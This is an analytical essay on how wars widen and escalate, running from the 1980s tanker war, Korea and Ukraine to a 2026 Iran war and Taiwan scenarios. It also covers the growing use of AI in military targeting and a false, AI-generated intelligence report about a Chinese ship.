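Shirkey treats the Pacific war as a continuation of the war in China, and the order of events supports him. The stalemate in China gave Japan a reason to move south, and the German victories in Europe made the move look possible, but neither was enough alone. Japan had been stuck in China for almost two years by the time France fell, and it moved into Indochina only after that. Washington and Tokyo also each took steps to deter the other that the other saw as threats.

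### The tanker war, 1984–88

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and by mid-1982 it had lost most of the ground it had taken. Unable to win on land, Iraq began a sustained campaign in 1984 against tankers carrying oil from Iran's main export terminal, Kharg Island. Iraq exported its own oil by pipeline, so Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack in return and instead attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were financing Iraq. Attacks on shipping rose from about 70 in 1984 to about 180 in 1987.

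Late in 1986 Kuwait asked both superpowers to protect its tankers. The Soviet Union agreed to lease Kuwait three Soviet ships. The Reagan administration did not want the Soviet navy guarding the Gulf's oil, so it offered to put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escort them. One major power's entry clearly helped to bring in another, as Yamamoto and Bremer would have expected.

American ships soon became targets. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake. Washington accepted this and went ahead with the escorts. On the first convoy, in July, one of the tankers struck an Iranian mine. Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands then sent minesweepers or other warships, some after first refusing. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank another American frigate. The US Navy then destroyed two oil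 platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in a day. On 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Outside navies entered the Iran-Iraq War in its seventh year, though neither Iran nor Iraq had planned at the outset to fight over neutral shipping. The United States never joined the land war. Its declared aim was to keep ships moving, so it could stop once shipping was safe, and Iran had good reason to avoid a full-scale fight with a second enemy. Iran accepted a ceasefire in July 1988. Its defeats on land probably mattered more than the American navy, but the navy added to the pressure, so outside entry may have helped to shorten the war as well as widen it.

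### The war with Iran in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran spread to neutral states and shipping much faster than the Iran–Iraq war had. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About a fifth of the world's oil and gas supplies normally pass through the strait. In March, Iran-backed groups across the region stepped up their attacks, and Gulf states intercepted growing numbers of missiles and drones (timeline in Gulf News, *Sanctions, strikes and mistrust keep the region trapped between diplomacy and escalation*, 2026).

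The Gulf states were convenient targets for Iran because they hosted American forces, but Iran attacked more than the bases. Engelland (2026), in *What the Iranian war ceasefire means for global trade*, reports that it hit oil infrastructure in Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, including the pipeline that lets Saudi Arabia export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz. The Gulf governments responded to the pressure in different ways. By mid-May, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, May 15, 2026* (2026), the Emirates had become more assertive towards Iran and closer to Israel, while Western diplomats said that Saudi Arabia was discussing a possible non-aggression pact with Tehran.

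The spread of the war also made it harder to end. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7–8 April, but within hours Israel launched its heaviest strikes yet on Lebanon. Iran called the strikes a breach and signalled new restrictions in the Strait of Hormuz, where only a handful of ships a day were getting through, as Gulf News' *Iran's grip on Strait of Hormuz alarms Gulf states* reported. In May Iran called an American effort to reopen the strait another violation.

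By June the two governments were bargaining mainly over the closure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz traffic faced a long road to recovery* describes American aims shifting in the opening weeks between changing Iran's regime, ending its nuclear programme and disarming it. When President Trump signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, he wanted above all to reopen the strait, and he offered relief from sanctions in return. Horizontal escalation had given Iran something to trade that it lacked before the war.

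The memorandum did not hold. In June Iran was using threats, attacks on ships and economic offers to win Gulf support for its control of the strait, though the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 25, 2026* (2026) judged that the Gulf states seemed to be resisting. In July attackers hit three ships that Iran accused of passing without its approval. Al Jazeera's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the United States struck coastal cities and then Tehran, that Iran fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states, and that Trump said he thought the truce was over. Ma (2026), in *The 'facade' of the U.S.-Iran ceasefire crumbles after largest round of fighting*, reported growing exchanges over the strait. The strait was still largely shut on 26 August, nearly six months after the war began, and Iran was negotiating an agreement with Oman to manage commercial traffic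 and exclude military vessels, according to Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026).

No other major power had entered the fighting by then. But this was a war between one major power, its ally and a regional state, so it is weak evidence of whether Russia or China would stay out of a war in which they had more at stake. It is better evidence of how quickly fighting can reach countries that host bases or sit beside a trade route.

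### How a war over Taiwan might spread

A war over Taiwan would start with several of these pressures already in place. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* noted that American officials increasingly thought a Chinese invasion unlikely before 2028, so what follows is inferred from older wars, treaties and imagined scenarios.

Japan would probably face the first decision, because American aircraft would need its bases, especially those on Okinawa, and the United States has agreed to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from them. Japanese law lets the country fight for a close partner if an attack on that partner threatens Japan's survival, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could meet that test. China would have to decide whether to strike the bases first. Doing so could destroy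 many aircraft on the ground, but it would almost certainly bring Japan into the war. If China waited, it would be relying on Tokyo to refuse permission while American forces prepared.

The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and has given American forces access to several sites in northern Luzon, close to Taiwan. But it has a much weaker military than Japan and more to fear from retaliation, so it might allow some uses of the sites, such as surveillance or supply, and forbid others. *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study based on four hypothetical wars, advises the US Air Force to expect allied contributions to vary from one war to another and even during a single war.

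A blockade would draw in outsiders more slowly. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and the ships that serve it belong to many countries. If China began stopping or sinking these ships, those countries' governments would have to accept the loss, reroute the ships or protect them. Escorts seemed a modest choice in 1987 and might again, but they would face a navy far stronger than Iran's. An American blockade of China would raise the same problem in the straits of Southeast Asia, where the United States would have to stop neutral ships close to the coasts of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore.

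A second crisis could begin in Korea. North Korea might attack or make threats while American forces were busy, or China might encourage it to, so that the United States had to keep aircraft and missiles in reserve. A crisis could also start by misunderstanding if American forces in South Korea went on alert for a war over Taiwan and Pyongyang took this as preparation for an attack on North Korea. In the Atlantic Council's *There will be no 'short, sharp' war*, Marine Corps planner Brian Kerg imagines Russia and North Korea siding with China, war engulfing the Korean peninsula, and the fighting continuing three years later. He offers this scenario as a correction to plans that stop after the first battle. He supports it with a few famous wars that grew, but this is a selective sample because many wars did not.

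The war in Ukraine is the best recent example of restraint. NATO countries have armed Ukraine for years without sending their armies to fight, and Russia has largely refrained from attacking the supply routes on their territory. Fear of nuclear war is probably a major reason both sides have held back. Such restraint would be harder to maintain in a war over Taiwan. Weapons reach Ukraine across its land borders with NATO members, but a country supplying Taiwan during a blockade would have to break through it. The United States would also probably be fighting from its allies' territory, whereas Ukraine fights from its own.

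So the low base rates are a poor guide to this war. A randomly chosen state is unlikely to join, but treaties, bases and their closeness to the fighting would all connect Japan and the Philippines to the war from the first day. Distant states would have much more freedom to wait, and their decisions would depend more on how long the war lasted and how it affected trade.

### When someone else wants the war

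A state or group outside a conflict may also try to make two others fight. During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a small nuclear power would set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) notes that this never happened but argues that technology is making it more plausible.

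He argues that AI and related tools make provocation easier. A third party without nuclear weapons could spread forged statements or images during a crisis, or use AI to help it break into the satellites and radars that warn of a missile attack. He also argues that leaders under pressure and flooded with information tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements, so they are more likely to react before anyone has checked the information. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was fictitious, and the exchange did not escalate.

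Belligerents used forgery to seek allies long before AI. In October 1941 President Roosevelt told Americans that he had a secret German map dividing South America into vassal states. British intelligence had probably forged it. The speech stirred up feeling against Germany, but the United States entered the war only after Pearl Harbor. Forgery usually works only when the target is already half-persuaded, and even then one document rarely decides whether a state goes to war.

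The main defence against such deception is attribution, or finding out who was responsible, and it can work even when the deception is skilled. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Security researchers showed within about a month that the clues were false, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A month was fast enough for an attack on a sporting event, but a government that thinks an enemy is blinding its warning satellites may have only minutes or hours to decide how to respond.

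A war that is already under way makes attacks even harder to attribute correctly, because the enemy is the obvious suspect. Suppose a cyberattack hits a warning radar, and the technical evidence is five times as likely if a third party did it as if the enemy did. In peacetime, an investigator who began with an even chance that the enemy was responsible should lower it to about 17 per cent. In the middle of a war, the same investigator might begin at 95 per cent, and the same evidence should lower that only to about 79 per cent. These figures are invented, but CNAS raised the same worry in its 2020 study, where hard-to-trace attacks in space, in cyberspace or on the seabed look like escalation by the other side. A denial from the enemy would help little, since it would also deny an attack it had carried out.

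Johnson's scenario is therefore more convincing as a way to worsen a war between powers that are already fighting than as a way to start a nuclear war in peacetime, when governments can call each other and wait. Even then, the provocation would have to affect something that both sides treat as vital, and the attacker would have to accept the risk that investigators would eventually identify it.

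## How limits on a war hold or give way over years

Some long wars have stayed limited. The United States and China fought each other in Korea for more than two and a half years without the war spreading beyond the peninsula or turning nuclear. Between 1965 and 1969, more than 300,000 Chinese troops served in North Vietnam, repairing railways and firing at American bombers, yet the United States and China avoided a second war. Russia's war in Ukraine is in its fifth year, and NATO's armies are still not fighting in it.

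These wars are the best evidence against a simple link between length and escalation. They are a biased sample, because wars that break the limit on using nuclear weapons are unlikely to last. But they show how the warring sides set limits, test them, and give up some while keeping others.

### Korea, 1950–53

The clearest limits in Korea were geographical. American aircraft bombed North Korea up to the Yalu, but President Truman refused to let them attack the airfields across the river in Manchuria, where enemy fighters were based. Some American pilots chased the fighters over the river anyway. China and the Soviet Union made no serious attempt to bomb the port of Busan or the air bases in Japan, which the United Nations forces depended on. Each side therefore had a sanctuary, a place its enemy could have attacked but left alone, and risked losing it by attacking the other's.

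Deniability also helped keep the Korean War limited. China called its army there "volunteers" and never declared war. From November 1950 Soviet pilots fought the Americans in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, under orders to stay away from the front and the sea to avoid capture. American officials knew about the pilots but kept quiet because they feared the public would demand retaliation. Secrecy let the two nuclear powers act as if they weren't fighting each other, though their small air war lasted more than two years.

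Armistice talks in the Korean War began in July 1951 and lasted two years and 17 days. About 45 per cent of American casualties came during the talks (Croucher 2026, *The Russia-Ukraine war's dangerous divergence*). Because the talks took up two-thirds of the war, the monthly casualty rate during them was only about 40 per cent of the earlier rate. On the ground, Korea therefore looks more like a case of falling risk than of rising risk.

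In the air, by contrast, the United States loosened its limits on what to bomb inside North Korea, though it still treated the border with China as a limit. In June 1952 American aircraft attacked North Korea's hydroelectric plants, including one on the Yalu that also supplied Manchuria, and in May 1953 they bombed irrigation dams and flooded farmland. Commanders hoped the damage would speed up the talks, which had stalled mainly over whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go.

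The United States also hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that his government had always been considering use of the atomic bomb, which alarmed the British prime minister so much that he flew to Washington. The next spring Truman sent atomic bombs to the western Pacific. In May 1953 Dulles told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the United States might fight harder and over a wider area if the talks failed. He expected Nehru to tell China, though Nehru later denied passing on any threat.

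Dulles's nuclear message cannot explain the main concession on prisoners, which came before it, although Eisenhower believed that the nuclear threat had ended the war. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, offered the concession on 30 March 1953, after Stalin's death on 5 March and seven weeks before Dulles met Nehru. The threat may have hurried the last details, and China's leaders may have worried about Eisenhower from the day he took office.

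### How small steps move a line

The Yalu was a limit based on a difference of kind, which Schelling thought the easiest sort to keep. Limits of degree are easier to wear down, because a government can take a step too small to be worth a war, wait, and take another. Once the enemy has let a step pass, that step becomes part of the normal conduct of the war, and the next one looks small by comparison.

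Lissner and Warden (2026), in *Ukraine and the New Way of War*, argue that thresholds are mostly made this way, during the war. Both worked on national security in the Biden administration. In their account, neither Washington nor Moscow knew the other's thresholds in February 2022, and each learned them by probing, signalling and adjusting. The United States "salami sliced" away nearly all the limits that Russia tried to set on Western help. They think that support for long-range strikes into Russia might have provoked an attack on NATO if it had come in the first days of the war. That support came after many smaller steps, and it did not provoke such an attack.

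Escalating in small steps is safer than taking one large step only if the enemy gets used to each step and its threshold for retaliating rises, or if a small overshoot brings a milder response than a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that neither is true, and that Russia would attack NATO once Western support reached a fixed point, equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The first step of 5 points carries a 5 per cent risk. If support reaches 60 without an attack, the point must lie in the remaining 40, so the next step of 5 carries a 12.5 per cent risk. The total risk of going from 0 to 60 is 60 per cent, whether NATO does it in twelve steps or one.

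Russia may also be bluffing, in which case no such point exists. If NATO initially thinks a bluff is as likely as not, reaching 60 safely should raise its estimate of that chance from 50 to 71 per cent. Yet even after this run of unpunished steps, the risk of the next one rises from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent, because if the point does exist, it must now be closer.

### Weapons and permissions for Ukraine

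The table shows how gradual the steps were. It draws mainly on Reuters' *Shifting red lines in West's support for Ukraine now allows strikes deep* (2024) and a timeline from The Moscow Times (2024). ATACMS is an American ballistic missile, and Storm Shadow is a British cruise missile.

| Date | Step | Limit that remained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Western governments agree to send their own tanks | No long-range missiles |
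| May 2023 | Britain sends Storm Shadow, with a range of up to 250 km | No use inside Russia |
| October 2023 | The United States supplies ATACMS with a range of 165 km | No use inside Russia |
| Early 2024 | ATACMS with a range of up to 300 km follow | No use inside Russia |
| May 2024 | Washington allows strikes with shorter-range American rockets on forces attacking Kharkiv from Russian soil | No ATACMS inside Russia |
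| July 2024 | The first F-16 fighters reach Ukraine | No ATACMS inside Russia |
| November 2024 | Washington allows ATACMS strikes deep inside Russia | Few missiles, and Western help needed to aim them |

The last step came almost 1,000 days into the war, when the United States lifted a limit on weapons. Russia had widened the war by bringing in North Korea, and Reuters' sources described the US decision as largely a response to the arrival of North Korean troops.

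Allies can also tighten permissions they have loosened. Under President Trump, the Pentagon gave the defence secretary the final say over Ukrainian strikes into Russia with Western long-range missiles, and he approved none for months, according to To Vima's *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine’s Use of Western Long-Range Missiles*. The Pentagon later eased the procedure. By then Ukraine was relying more on drones it built itself, some of them partly autonomous, and no ally could veto their use. In July 2026 its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine no longer needed other countries' permission to strike Russia, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Україна більше не потребує дозволів для ударів по Росії*.

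Ukraine's allies still disagree about how far it should go in striking Russia. *UK to resupply Ukraine with more Storm Shadow missiles to strike Russia* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that Britain agreed in October to send more of the missiles. *US criticises Ukraine's 'deep strike' campaign against Russia* (Euronews, 2026) reports that a month later the United States was objecting to the whole campaign.

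### The nuclear alarm of 2022 and the new doctrine

The most dangerous moment so far probably came in autumn 2022, before any of the steps in the table. Ukraine had broken through near Kharkiv and was pressing Russian forces at Kherson. American officials feared that the Russian front would collapse, opening the way to Crimea and threatening Putin's rule. In September Putin said that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff". William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk" of nuclear use if the Russian lines collapsed, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, put the odds at 50-50.

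The lines held, so nobody knows what Putin would have done if they had broken. He also had the option of mobilising more soldiers. Freedman writes that by September Putin had realised Russia faced a humiliating defeat unless it did so and put its economy on a war footing. In the same speech as the nuclear threat, Putin announced the call-up of about 300,000 reservists. As in the CSIS games, the pressure to escalate came from impending defeat.

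Russia later lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine allowed their use against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Harvard's Belfer Center interprets that clause as an attempt to dissuade the West from helping Ukraine.

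Putin signed the doctrine on 19 November 2024, the day Ukraine first fired ATACMS into Russia. Ukraine then fired Storm Shadow missiles as well, and within days Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine (ABC News, *The week that upped the stakes of the Ukraine war*). The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none, and Russia did not fire it at the countries that had supplied the ATACMS and Storm Shadows.

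Ukraine has since met some of the doctrine's conditions, if they are read literally. One is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border, and Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night. Another is action against military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on lorries to destroy or damage a number of bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia answered with more conventional strikes. It could argue that its submarines and land-based missiles were still safe. The doctrine also sets no number for a massive launch, and such vague wording lets a government back away from a threat, though it also makes the threat cover more.

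Russian officials still threaten nuclear use. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but added that any response would depend on proportionality (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). A threshold that the enemy has already crossed without consequence does little to deter the next step. The Polish institute PISM had judged in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that the lower declared threshold did not increase the danger of nuclear use in this war, and events so far bear that out.

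### Did caution prevent a wider war or prolong this one?

One reading of this record is that gradual steps worked. NATO gave Ukraine enough to survive, Russia got used to each kind of help, and the war stayed inside its main limits. The other reading is that Russia was never going to attack NATO for supplying missiles, so years of hesitation gained nothing and gave Russia time to recover.

Some of the delay had little to do with fear of escalation. Lissner and Warden write that money, limited stocks and doubts about the weapons' usefulness explain most of the Biden administration's decisions. They had reason to defend that administration, but they concede that it held back some weapons and restricted Ukraine for longer than necessary. Reuters gives more weight to fear of escalation, reporting that it was the reason Washington held back ATACMS and one reason Germany hesitated over tanks.

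The delay let Russia intensify its bombardment of cities, power stations and front-line positions, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Lissner and Warden think that ATACMS missiles delivered earlier could have hit airfields and supply hubs during the fighting of 2023 and 2024. But it is hard to show that the missiles would have shortened the war. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2024) counted only a few Ukrainian attacks a month with ATACMS and Storm Shadow, while Russia made similar strikes almost daily. American officials expected little change in the military balance because Ukrainian drones could already reach targets deep in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Russia Exchange Missile Fire After U.S. Shift*.

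Ukraine's boldest moves are a better test of Russia's threats because they were sudden. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region with American equipment and without asking Washington, and eventually held as much as 530 square miles. Russia did not use nuclear weapons or attack NATO in response to either the invasion or the attack on its bombers. This only partly supports the second reading, because Ukraine carried out both operations and Moscow might have reacted differently to NATO troops in Kursk.

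The alarm of 2022 complicates both readings, because American intelligence worried more about the collapse of the Russian army than about any particular weapon. If that worry was right, officials who argued for months over missile ranges were watching the wrong threshold, and the most effective help, delivered early enough to rout the Russians, might have been the most dangerous. In hindsight, officials seem to have exaggerated the danger of sending Western missiles, but not that of a sudden Russian defeat.

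### Pressure outside Ukraine

Russia has also tested limits. Lissner and Warden list jamming of Western satellites, sabotage in Europe and flights into NATO airspace, all short of an open attack. Because Russia denies much of this, each NATO government can choose how seriously to treat it.

The incidents became more serious in late 2026. On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in southeastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from where European troops were rehearsing for a peacekeeping mission in Ukraine. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a probable provocation. Some Poles want to shoot down approaching missiles while still over Ukraine, but NATO had reached no consensus on this by 1 December, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Estonia closed its border crossings with Russia after blaming Russian military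 intelligence for an arson attack on a drone maker. Moscow denied involvement and warned of open war, according to ABC News' *US and NATO need to 'push' Putin* (2026).

Ukraine was widening the war at sea. On 21 November its drones set fire to a Russian cargo ship, which drifted into Finnish waters. The next day seven Ukrainian sea drones launched from a mother ship sank a Russian corvette at Benghazi in Libya, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). Benghazi is about 1,500 miles from the front.

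All this happened while American officials talked of a peace deal by January. Croucher suggests that the prospect of a settlement caused some of the violence, since each side wants a stronger position before the bargaining ends. The bombing of North Korea during the armistice talks fits that idea. But a deal may not be close, because Russia has refused a ceasefire until there is a full settlement, and its officials have dismissed the security guarantees that American officials say Russia accepts.

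Russia made three daytime strikes in a row on Kyiv and other cities in early December (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*). CIA director John Ratcliffe thinks that Putin has promised victory this winter and will have to consider diplomacy if the offensive fails (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*). But a leader who has staked so much on one season might instead take bigger risks, as losing leaders have before.

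### Why signals of restraint fail

To keep a limit, a state needs its enemy to notice that it is doing so. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis simulation that he helped organise in the 2010s, with Chinese and American participants and US military funding. During a simulated maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, because the carrier now seemed well placed to launch attacks and harder for China to hit.

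Both interpretations were sensible, because a navy might pull a carrier back either to calm things down or to prepare for a fight. If the Chinese team had put the chance of an American attack at 30 per cent, and thought a country planning an attack was twice as likely to make this move as one that wasn't, it should have raised its estimate to 46 per cent. To reassure the Chinese team, the Americans needed to do something that would have made an attack harder, such as sending the carrier into port for repairs.

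One simulation cannot show how often this happens, but a long war would give it more chances. If one side stops bombing for a week, the other cannot easily tell whether its enemy is showing restraint, has run short of missiles or is preparing something bigger. A ceasefire offer can look like a plan to rearm.

### Hotlines and back channels

A direct explanation can sometimes clear up such doubts. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline, a teleprinter link set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. The Soviet navy could check this by watching where they went.

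China had no diplomatic relations with Washington before it entered the Korean War, so in October 1950 Zhou sent a warning through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar. American officials thought Panikkar too friendly to China to be reliable. In 1965 Beijing wanted to keep American troops out of North Vietnam, and it gave its message to the British chargé d'affaires. Washington took this message seriously, both because it trusted the messenger more and because it remembered that China had entered the Korean War after the earlier warning.

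A communication channel doesn't help in a crisis if the other side doesn't answer. When an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, and America's top general, Mark Milley, could not reach his Russian counterpart by phone. That crisis eased because radar data showed that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences.

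Other channels between Washington and Moscow did carry messages that autumn. The Biden administration privately warned Russia of serious consequences if it used nuclear weapons, and encouraged China and India to advise against it. Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara. When Russia fired its new missile two years later, the Kremlin said it had notified Washington about half an hour before the launch, which reduced the chance that anyone would mistake the missile for a nuclear attack. Whether the 2022 warnings changed Putin's mind is unknown, because the collapse they were meant for never happened.

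### When both major powers fight directly

In Ukraine, the most important limit has been that American and Russian forces do not fight each other. A war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would probably break that limit on the first day. Lissner and Warden expect the two sides to bargain instead over strikes on each other's territory, attacks on power grids and financial systems, and nuclear use. They want the United States to spare the satellites that help control nuclear weapons, and to probe with selective strikes on bases in Russia or China that are used to launch attacks. This is in tension with RAND's advice to be able to defeat an invasion with few or no strikes on the Chinese mainland.

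Probing would also be riskier in a direct war. Russia could answer an American decision by bombing Ukraine, which hurt a country Washington cared about without killing Americans. With American and Chinese forces already fighting, each response would fall on one of the two powers or its allies. Deniability would matter less too, although governments might still hide cyberattacks or sabotage.

Allies could push a major power toward escalation or restraint. Ukraine took more risks than Washington wanted, partly because a wider war might have helped it. Lissner and Warden suggest that a Russian nuclear strike could have reversed these positions, because Ukraine would have feared another strike while the United States would have been determined to show that Russia gained nothing by using nuclear weapons. Japan or Taiwan might likewise want to stop when Washington wanted to continue.

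Lissner and Warden, like Rovner, expect restraint to lengthen a war, and they warn that the United States might escalate early to avoid a long war if it is unprepared for one. Testing an opponent's limits gradually also takes time. Washington took almost 1,000 days to go from refusing Ukraine long-range missiles to letting it fire them deep into Russia, but in CNAS's war games the United States had run out of its best missiles by day 45.

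## How AI changes targeting and intelligence in a long war

AI now lets armed forces prepare attacks in minutes, whereas Washington took years to learn how much help for Ukraine Russia would tolerate. Whether this speed makes a long war more dangerous depends on what people do with the time AI saves and how many of its mistakes they catch. Most of the evidence comes from the wars in Iran and Ukraine, each of which directly involves only one major power.

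### From sensor to strike

Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can examine. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines all these sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Sorting data can calm a crisis if it shows that an enemy is not preparing to attack, but it can also alarm the enemy by making its forces harder to hide.

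Software also helps to name targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Either way, long target lists now take little effort to produce. When NATO began its air war over Kosovo in 1999, it had only about 50 approved targets, and its planners spent weeks finding more. AI removes this kind of shortage, which slows a campaign whether or not anyone wants restraint.

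Maven can also pick the unit best placed to strike and suggest the direction of attack and the munitions, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March. A plan that scores well on distance and the chance of a hit may still be terrible if the enemy counts the target among its nuclear forces, which no sensor can measure. But the same software could help leaders show restraint by speeding up work on the alternative sets of targets that RAND recommended.

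Software also steers some weapons. A commander in contact with a drone can call off its attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the enemy offers a ceasefire, but a drone that can finish the attack alone will carry on after losing contact. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can do this. Airwars notes that Anthropic has refused to remove safeguards that stop the US military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

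### Speed and an enemy's signals

In March The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a statement that AI tools could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. Signaling between governments has not sped up to match, because officials still have to judge the messenger and interpret the message, as they did with Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950.

Suppose a warning takes three days to have an effect, and hitting one in 2,000 of the targets would cross a line the attacker doesn't know about. At 50 strikes a day, the attacker makes 150 strikes in those three days and has a 7 per cent chance of crossing such a line. At 1,000 a day, it makes 3,000 strikes, and the chance is 78 per cent.

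No force could strike at that rate for long with its best weapons. After the first weeks of a major war, good missiles would probably be scarcer than targets. The speed of AI targeting may therefore matter most at the start, when the two sides know least about each other's escalation thresholds.

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If leaders must respond to an attack within 24 hours and analysts need 18 to work out what happened, six hours remain for the decision. If AI cuts the analysis to two hours, 22 remain. Better information should also prevent some miscalculations. In autumn 1950, American intelligence missed most of the Chinese troops entering Korea, who marched at night and hid by day. Software that compared images of the same roads every morning might have found them.

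This argument holds only if leaders keep the time AI saves. If the enemy also uses AI, leaders may feel they have to act sooner, and commanders may spend the extra hours hitting more targets instead of checking each one. Knowing where forces are also does not reveal why they moved, as the misread American carrier in Swaine's simulation showed.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

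ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) sets out how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

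Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two sources told CNN armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced the claim, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, and CNN could not find out what it was carrying.

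The formatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. People might treat a chatbot's answer on a screen as provisional, but commanders were used to relying on reports in the official format. When the analyst used AI again to put the unchecked answer into that format, it looked as if someone had checked it.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if someone had died. Beijing would have known the accusation was false and might have seen it as a pretext. This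 would have been accidental escalation, even though every officer would have acted deliberately.

The *Yinhe* affair shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. But AI lets one analyst produce many more claims, and when the analyst is looking for something rare, most of the alarms will be false. Suppose software checks 20,000 cargoes, two of which contain weapons components. If it flags both and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the rest, it produces about 100 false alarms, and a flagged cargo has about a 2 per cent chance of containing the components.

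*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive) reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

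### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited a reported death toll of at least 175, including about 120 children. A preliminary American inquiry found that U.S. forces were probably responsible.

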